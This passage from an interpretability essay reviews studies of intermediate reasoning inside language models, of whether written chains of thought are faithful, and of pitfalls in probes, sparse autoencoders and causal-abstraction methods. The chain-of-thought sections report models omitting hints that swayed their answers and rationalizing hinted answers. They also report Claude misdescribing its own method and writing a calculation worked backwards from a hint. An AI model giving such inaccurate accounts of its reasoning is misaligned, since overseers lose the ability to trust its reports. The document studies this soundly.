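The middle stage resembles the attention heads in small transformers that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy whatever followed it, but it works on roles instead of words. To test this account, the researchers copied the outputs of these heads between prompts with different patterns or with the words in different roles. The model's predictions changed as the account implied.

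Here the intermediate result is a role that any word can fill. This comes closer than the Texas example to what Shea means by a computation that works the same way whatever the subject, and it weakens the old argument that neural networks cannot handle variables. But ABA is a very simple rule. A proof may require a model to keep track of many variables and decide which rule to apply, and these experiments do not test whether models can do that.

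### A shared space for intermediate results

If Claude has a general way of passing results between steps, changing "France" to "China" inside the model should change its answers about capitals, languages and continents all at once. Gurnee and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They borrowed the idea of a workspace from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

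Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction in activation space that makes a model more likely to say a given word, now or later. They make a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ and calculate how it affects the final layer at that token and later ones. The average over 1,000 prompts is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

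Applying $J_\ell$ and then the model's final matrix to an activation gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts identifies what a direction generally makes the model likely to output, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

When Claude processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

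In longer calculations, the lens shows intermediate results in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$ without writing anything, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested directly whether different computations can reuse the same intermediate result. They swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, including ones about a country's capital, language and continent. The identical swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a way that the lens does not match. These results show that different computations can use the same intermediate result, which the Dallas experiment could not show,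 but a success rate of about half, even at double strength, is far from what a universal system would produce.

The model uses the result in some tasks but not in others. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A probe that detected "Spanish" in both cases would not have revealed this difference.

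In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. With the most extensive removal, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its working. Anthropic's summary of these experiments, that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", seems too strong because the model could still solve many of the mathematics problems by writing out its working.

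### Two steps in order, or one sum?

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic also published, outside researchers welcomed the findings but questioned how closely they match global workspace theory. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, point out that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while a transformer has none within a forward pass. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues do not think the case for a workspace is conclusive. A claim about reasoning depends on whether the swaps reveal separate steps, not on this comparison with the brain.

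Neel Nanda, who had earlier studied Othello-GPT and modular addition, raised a more relevant doubt in the same commentary. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could connect champagne with a general "Frenchness", work out in parallel that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together to get "Paris". It might never identify France first and then look up its capital. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer. This could also explain why California features produced "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment.

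If Nanda's alternative were right, swapping Paris should work about as well as swapping France in the same layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive and accepts that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. He also considers the arithmetic sequence strong evidence, because the values appear in exactly the order the calculation needs them.

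When Nanda tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, he found similar effects in several tests. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in his set-up or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Redwood's question about Tesla would be a better test, because Tesla's age at death has no special connection with radon until the model treats 86 as an atomic number.

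## Checking whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The Dallas and spider experiments examined steps that a model takes without writing them down. Reasoning models write out their steps at length, but reading them may not be enough to learn how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the technique, described the written steps as "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but noted that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

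*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical model response to a question about the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model calculates the longest side as √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

This text could be misleading. The triangle appears in many textbooks, so the model may have had the answer before it wrote anything. The answer may have come from something the text never mentions, such as a note elsewhere in the prompt. Or writing may have helped only by giving the model more forward passes, in which case other words might have worked as well. Claude misdescribed its own method when researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had carried digits, but they had found it using estimates and last-digit rules.

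Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps and not on a hidden motive, and the text includes every critical cause. They do not expect the text to describe every internal computation. They also want sound logic, but a model could reason badly and describe its reasoning accurately, so soundness seems better treated as a separate question.

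### Planting a hint

One test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If its chain of thought argues for B without mentioning the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested a subtler hint by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that option even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which justified the wrong answers in detail.

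Those models came before reasoning models. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, using questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of a chain doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

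Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was much lower for some kinds of hint than for others, and a model's developer and training method predicted it better than the model's size did.

These percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints that expressed someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, and suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers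 are short summaries that leave most things out.

### Is leaving out a hint the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text cannot include everything that happens in a large network, so a model may describe part of its reasoning accurately but omit the hint.

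To test this, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint and $k = 16$, this probability was close to 90 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, the probability hardly rose with $k$.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain independently has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, then 16 chains will include at least one mention with probability

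$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

A model can therefore score well on this measure while leaving out the hint nine times out of ten. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but someone reading a single chain cannot rely on it to do so.

The difference between an incomplete text and a false one still matters. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a calculation that included the value 0.8 and ended in 4, but its attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. The text was false, not just incomplete, because it presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation that had not produced it.

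### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

If a tester changes the triangle's longest side from 13 to 16 in the written reasoning and the model then answers 33, it has used the written number. If it still answers 30, it may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a good reasoner would. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found written reasoning in which models made errors and later used the right values without mentioning the correction. These written steps do not lead to the answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside them.

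Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so some of these chains had affected the answer even though they did not mention the hint. But in most settings, the majority of answers stayed the same. The models were small and many of the questions were easy, so the models may not have needed to write anything.

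The opposite experiment is to insert reasoning from another problem. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that can reason in "continuous thoughts", which are lists of numbers fed back into the model in place of written words. Transplanting these lists from another problem changed only 2.5 per cent of the answers, and deleting them all changed 10.7 per cent. Transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95.0 per cent. The text had a much stronger influence on the answers, although the model might have copied a number from it without following the steps.

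### When meaningless text helps

A model may benefit from writing out a chain of thought even if the meaning of the text doesn't matter. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler tokens could replace a chain of thought on some tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) also cites evidence that garbled or mixed-language chains can still help.

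Filler tokens give a model extra positions to compute at, but unlike a written intermediate result such as "13", they cannot carry a result back to the first layer. They should therefore help when a model can work on several parts of a problem in parallel, but not when the problem needs a longer sequence of dependent steps than the layers allow.

Arthur's own experiment suggests that the length of the text a model writes at least reflects the difficulty of the problem. He asked 120 people to choose the better explanation of events in 160 short stories, and gave the same problems to eight models. After he controlled for problem length, the models wrote more on the problems that took people longer, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.55. The pattern held even for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. This makes it less likely that the models write a fixed amount for show, but we cannot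 learn from token counts whether they use the meaning of the words.

### Reading the answer before the text

If the answer is already fixed when a model starts to write, a probe might detect it in the activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model switches to the answer a hint suggests and then justifies it. They used Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and kept only chains of thought that did not mention the hint.

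For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with and without the hint. A model that answered A without the hint and B with a hint for B counted as motivated. If it chose B both times, its answer merely agreed with the hint, and if it chose A both times, it had resisted the hint.

Using activations from before the model wrote its first word, the probes predicted whether its reasoning would be motivated. The chance that a probe ranked a random motivated case above a random case of another kind ranged from 65 to 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

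This does not show that the model had already settled on the hinted answer. A model is probably easier to sway when it does not know the answer, so the probe might be detecting uncertainty about the question.

The researchers also used a probe to identify which option the hint had suggested. In one layer of Qwen, with a hint from an expert, the probe's accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the chain, fell to nearly 25 per cent (the level of guessing) in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the probe could also identify the suggested option at the end in cases where the model did not follow the hint, so its success does not prove that the hint affected the answer.

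Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, both detected and altered models' decisions about whether to call a tool, meaning an external program the model can use. In some cases a linear probe could read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction associated with the decision reversed it in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote a justification for the new decision instead of resisting it.

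This is good evidence that an early internal state can shape both the decision and the reasons the model gives for it. But choosing whether to use a tool is much simpler than solving a mathematics problem, where the model may have no answer to commit to until it has worked through the problem.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, handled easier and harder questions. The easier questions came from MMLU and mostly required recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, the most difficult part of GPQA, and usually required several steps.

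The researchers used a probe at points throughout each chain of thought to predict the model's final answer from its activations so far. At the same points, they also cut off the text and made the model answer immediately. They then gave another language model the text up to that point and asked whether the first model had indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer near the beginning, well before the text gave it away. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the outside reader rose as the text went on. A value near zero means that the answer became readable inside the model at about the same rate as in the text:

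| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 provides the best evidence here that written steps matter more on hard problems. When researchers cut off its text early on these problems, it usually could not give the answer it would have reached by continuing. The difference between easy and hard problems is smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, so even on hard ones it may reach an answer before its text shows it.

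On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the confidence of the probe of DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90 per cent from start to finish. Boppana and colleagues call the written reasoning in these cases performative. That seems a little harsh, since someone who is sure of an answer may still sensibly check it.

An early answer can also change. In one case, the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. Later in the text, the model noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

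Such moments of reconsidering or backtracking were about twice as common per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout as when it was, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But they did not consistently come before or after the internal changes, so the experiment does not show whether writing "wait" makes a model reconsider or the model writes it because it has already begun to reconsider.

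### Patching along the chain

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for the attention heads that connect the text to the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 simple word problems. One prompt led it to write out its steps and another led it to answer directly.

The researchers saved the output of every head at each token of the written chain. They then copied these outputs, one at a time, into the run without written steps, just after "The answer is". Because single heads had little effect, they grouped the results by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, and picked the three most influential heads for each group. Copying the outputs of all these heads at once moved the model's predictions towards those it made with a chain of thought. Activations from a different problem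 helped less, and random ones did not have the same effect.

When the researchers switched off the selected heads while the model wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell from 65.63 per cent to zero. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.50 per cent. In a tougher control, they switched off heads selected by the same procedure but with random activations, and accuracy fell to 12.50 per cent. The test had only 32 problems, so this control differed from the main result by four correct answers.

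The experiment supports the idea that processing a chain changes the computation behind the answer, but the heads may not be specific to reasoning. Without them, the model sometimes failed to produce the phrase that introduces the answer, or confused the problem with the example in the prompt. Dura and colleagues also do not claim that each written step describes what the model did. They cite work by Keito Kudo and colleagues that comes closer to showing this, in which models computed the results of arithmetic problems step by step as they wrote.

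### Features that respond to reasoning words

Researchers also look for features that are active when a model reasons. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of features at a time.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They chose ten words the model used unusually often when it reasoned, like "perhaps" and "alternatively", and looked for features that were active around them. After inspecting the top 200 features by hand, they concluded that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

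Strengthening one of these features raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME exam from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gain was four more correct answers. The researchers had also selected the most promising features beforehand. In a preliminary test on other mathematics problems, only 9 of the 46 features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that apparent reasoning features respond to words typical of reasoning text, not to reasoning itself. They selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into passages without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent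 of the features.

The researchers then had a language model write counterexamples for the features that had not responded to the words alone. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated these features, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate them. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation $h$ with feature strengths $z$ by minimising

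$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. If the directions are at right angles, the best solution reduces each strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1 in a single direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.1 in each of 100 others. The two parts are equally large, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the autoencoder reduces the strength for "wait" to 0.8 and all the others to zero, so only the word remains. Real autoencoders are more complicated, so this example shows how the problem could arise, not how often it does.

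Strengthening a feature for "wait" could still improve a model's answers if it makes the model write "wait" more often and the model usually checks its work after that word. The exam result is therefore compatible with Ma and colleagues' explanation.

### Is the reasoning in the text or behind it?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three accounts of why chains of thought help. The reasoning might happen mainly in the written text, or mainly in hidden states that the text only partly reflects. The third account is that the benefit comes mostly from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

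Wang favours the hidden-state account as the default. He cites probes that predict whether an answer will be correct before the text reveals it, and experiments in which changing a few internal features improved accuracy without written steps. He thinks the filler results support the extra-computation account on some tasks, but that extra computation alone cannot explain why particular internal states matter so much.

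He also admits that most experiments do not distinguish between the three accounts, because a chain of thought changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together. He would reconsider if multiple experiments that held computation fixed showed that changing the meaning of the text had more effect than changing the hidden states.

The choice between text and hidden states seems partly artificial, because a model needs hidden states both to write "13" and to use it later. A person doing a long sum on paper likewise needs both the brain and the paper. Wang accepts that text can be essential to the process when a task forces the model to rely on it.

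Barez and colleagues make a more limited claim than their title suggests. They object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks, but still consider it useful for communication. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7 per cent relied on the text as an account of how the model worked. Zaman and Srivastava, in turn, do not claim that every chain is faithful. The two sides mainly disagree about how much it proves when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint.

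### What a written chain can add to the evidence

A correct chain of reasoning can support a claim about a model's abilities even if it is unfaithful. If a model writes a valid proof of a new theorem, mathematicians can check each step without knowing what happened inside the model. Such a proof is much harder to explain by luck or memory than a correct final number.

Showing that a model reached its answer by following the steps it wrote requires evidence beyond the steps themselves. A model can learn from human writing what an argument looks like, including the pauses and corrections, so a convincing style is weak evidence that it followed them.

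A better test than the familiar triangle would use a right triangle with shorter sides of 7 and 9, which give a longest side of about 11.4 and a perimeter of about 27.4. The tester would first check that the model cannot answer immediately, or after writing as many filler tokens as the reasoning contains, then change the written 11.4 to 12.4 and let the model continue. If it consistently answered 28.4, and its answers also followed the altered number with other triangles, it would be using the written number as an intermediate result, though the tester would still not know how it had calculated the square root.

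## Checking that the interpretation itself is sound

To find out how a model calculated a square root, a researcher would have to look inside it. She might find features that she labels "square root" and a circuit that connects them to the answer. But this kind of explanation can be as convincing, and as wrong, as a chain of thought. Several teams have shown this by applying popular interpretation methods to networks that had learned nothing, or to networks so small that the researchers could check nearly every explanation.

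### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 spots separately and accept any result that has a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, about 500 spots will pass even if none of them responds to the photographs.

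*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film-review sentence was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it might not remove the probe's success, because even a random network passes on information about the words in its input. A probe could learn that sentences containing "awful" are usually negative.

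The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on many random copies of the network. If $m$ out of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{m + 1}{B + 1}$$

For example, if 7 out of 100 random copies do as well, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

This test changed the results of three probing experiments. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies. The third experiment tested whether probes on a small model, Pythia-160m, could predict where places are in the world. The model's embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced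 this to about 38 per cent, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Those layers had apparently learned something about geography in training, though much less than the probe's raw score might suggest.

BERT fails the test because the probe found no clear sign that its layers add information about sentiment, though BERT may still have some. What the layers add usually matters most for claims about reasoning. For instance, the embedding of "Dallas" may already contain some information about Texas, so a probe that reads "Texas" from it may not have found anything the model worked out.

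### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features, then judge the features by how easy they are to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated it.

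In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. In a control where each word received a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. High scores therefore required some regularity in the autoencoders' input, but training did not have to produce it. Heap and colleagues suggest that it may come from the language itself, since any particular word or topic appears in only a few passages, and a random network may preserve this pattern.

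Still, features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This simple measure of how features relate to tokens showed a difference that the scores for descriptions did not show. Heap and colleagues also mention work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, so the problem may be worse for ordinary text.

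Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made the autoencoder partly random instead. In some versions, they fixed either the directions of the features or the patterns that activate them at random values. In another, the directions could change during training, but only a little. These are the scores for one of Google's Gemma 2 models:

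| What the score measures | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features rebuild the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version with slightly movable directions, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a learned part of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, so the directions are less random than they sound. But if an autoencoder needs to learn so little to do well, we cannot conclude from a good score that it has found the features the model uses.

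The last row is the most worrying, because interventions are supposed to be stronger evidence than descriptions. Changing a feature and getting the expected output shows that the altered activations matter, but not that the feature is a natural unit of the model's computation. Showing that the activations matter may be enough to support the claim that Claude uses Texas as an intermediate step, as long as the change affects information about the state and not something else.

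### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

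The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit. They found 85 that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes whether at least one input is 1 if the cut-off is 0.5, and whether both are 1 if the cut-off is 1.5.

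Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Here they used the stricter standard of causal abstraction, which requires that changing a step in the algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

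The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they learn many tasks. But the final layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 working circuits.

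These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with an unnecessary neuron added count as two, and many of the explanations differ only in where they place a step. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms can pass the same strict test.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always leave a single candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher disables either neuron, the network still gives the right answer using the other. She would find two equally simple circuits, one through $A$ and one through $B$, and have no reason to prefer either.

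She can tell the candidate circuits apart with a better experiment. If she sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1. A circuit containing only $B$ would output 0, so she can rule it out. A similar change to $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$, which leaves only the circuit containing both neurons. Claude's two routes to "Austin" are a more complicated case of the same kind. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates.

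Méloux and colleagues also consider whether researchers could accept several explanations at once. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a model. It would not satisfy Grzankowski, who wants to know whether the model uses a competent process or a dumb one. A tester may still be able to answer him without finding a unique explanation. If every explanation that fits the evidence includes an intermediate step for Texas, it does not matter much which neurons carry it. If only some do, the question is still open.

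### How any network can match any algorithm

Researchers who test for causal abstraction rarely find an algorithm's variables in individual neurons, so they first apply a mathematical map to the activations and look for the variables in the result. The map is usually linear, in practice something like a rotation of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

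The idea is easiest to see with the earlier example of a model that adds three numbers. The researcher suspects that the model first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. Suppose that it does nothing of the kind. A sufficiently complicated map can still make her hypothesis appear correct:

1. Each input produces its own activations at every layer, so the activations identify the input. This is one of the assumptions.
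2. The map can therefore assign the right value of $S$ to every set of activations. It labels those for 2 + 3 + 4 with "$S = 5$", although the model never added 2 and 3.
3. The researcher replaces this label with "$S = 8$" from another sum. According to her algorithm, the answer should now be 8 + 4 = 12.
4. She uses the map in reverse to turn the new labels back into activations. By another assumption, every answer is reachable from some activations at that layer, so the map can select activations that lead to "12".

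The experiment succeeds every time, but only because the map stores the right response for every case, much as Block's machine does. The remaining assumptions are that someone could in principle list all the inputs, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it already performs the task.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the algorithm works out the order in which the names appear. A complicated map matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With a linear map, the match for the largest model improved roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

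This is a good argument for using simple maps, and a familiar one to people who use probes, since a flexible probe can itself perform the computation it is supposed to detect. But nobody has shown that models store everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps might miss an algorithm the model runs, while one who allows any map will find algorithms it doesn't run.

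Testing the map on new inputs partly solves this problem. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match was poor. The map had learned something specific to the training names rather than a general way to read the order of names from the activations. The maps did work on new sentences that used familiar names, so the result depends on which new inputs are chosen.

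### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how, even with a linear map, an intervention may change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The researcher then gets the result she predicted, but for the wrong reason.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but if it were negative, later layers would push the model towards "Sacramento". The model gets "Austin" from some other part of the network.

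A researcher now copies only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ from the California run to the Texas run. She removes the Texas activation's own diagonal part and adds the one from California:

$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) + (-0.5, -0.5) = (0, -1)$$

The second number is now negative, so the model outputs "Sacramento". Of the two numbers that the diagonal direction combines, only the first tracks the state and only the second affects the answer. The result therefore makes it look, wrongly, as if the direction represents the state and the model uses it.

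A researcher can catch this in two fairly simple ways. She can copy the whole activation, which changes $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ and does not affect the answer. It would be strange for part of an activation to change the answer when the whole does not. She can also check whether the altered activation resembles anything the model produces on ordinary text, which $(0, -1)$ does not. The same concern applies to other interventions that push activations outside their usual range. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to strengthen the features they inserted for places that are not American states, so those results are a little less secure than the swap from Texas to California.

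In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the method that Makelov's team had criticised. One of their arguments, according to Méloux and colleagues, was that the explanations it produces are still useful for predicting and manipulating the model. That is a reasonable defence if someone wants to control what a model does, but it seems too weak for deciding whether a model reasons, because that depends on how the model reaches its answers when nobody is interfering.

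### What a replacement model leaves out

The replacement model behind Claude's attribution graphs needs error terms wherever it differs from the original model, and nobody has interpreted what those terms contain. A graph could show a clear path from Dallas to Austin while an important part of the computation passed through those error terms.

For autoencoders, researchers usually measure the gap by the explained variance. If $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ the copy and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, it is

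$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. A copy can score high and still leave out something important. Suppose 95 per cent of the variation in a model's activations comes from the topic of the text and 5 per cent from the digit it carries when adding. A copy that reproduces the topic exactly and ignores the digit will score 0.95, but the model would get sums wrong if it used that copy instead of its own activations.

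To test how much an autoencoder can miss, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as is likely in a real model. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered nearly every one.

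The artificial activations are much simpler than a language model's, so these percentages may not apply to autoencoders trained on real models. The bias towards common features is still plausible, because autoencoders are trained to reduce their average error. If a step in a model's reasoning depends on a rare feature, the autoencoder may leave that feature out.

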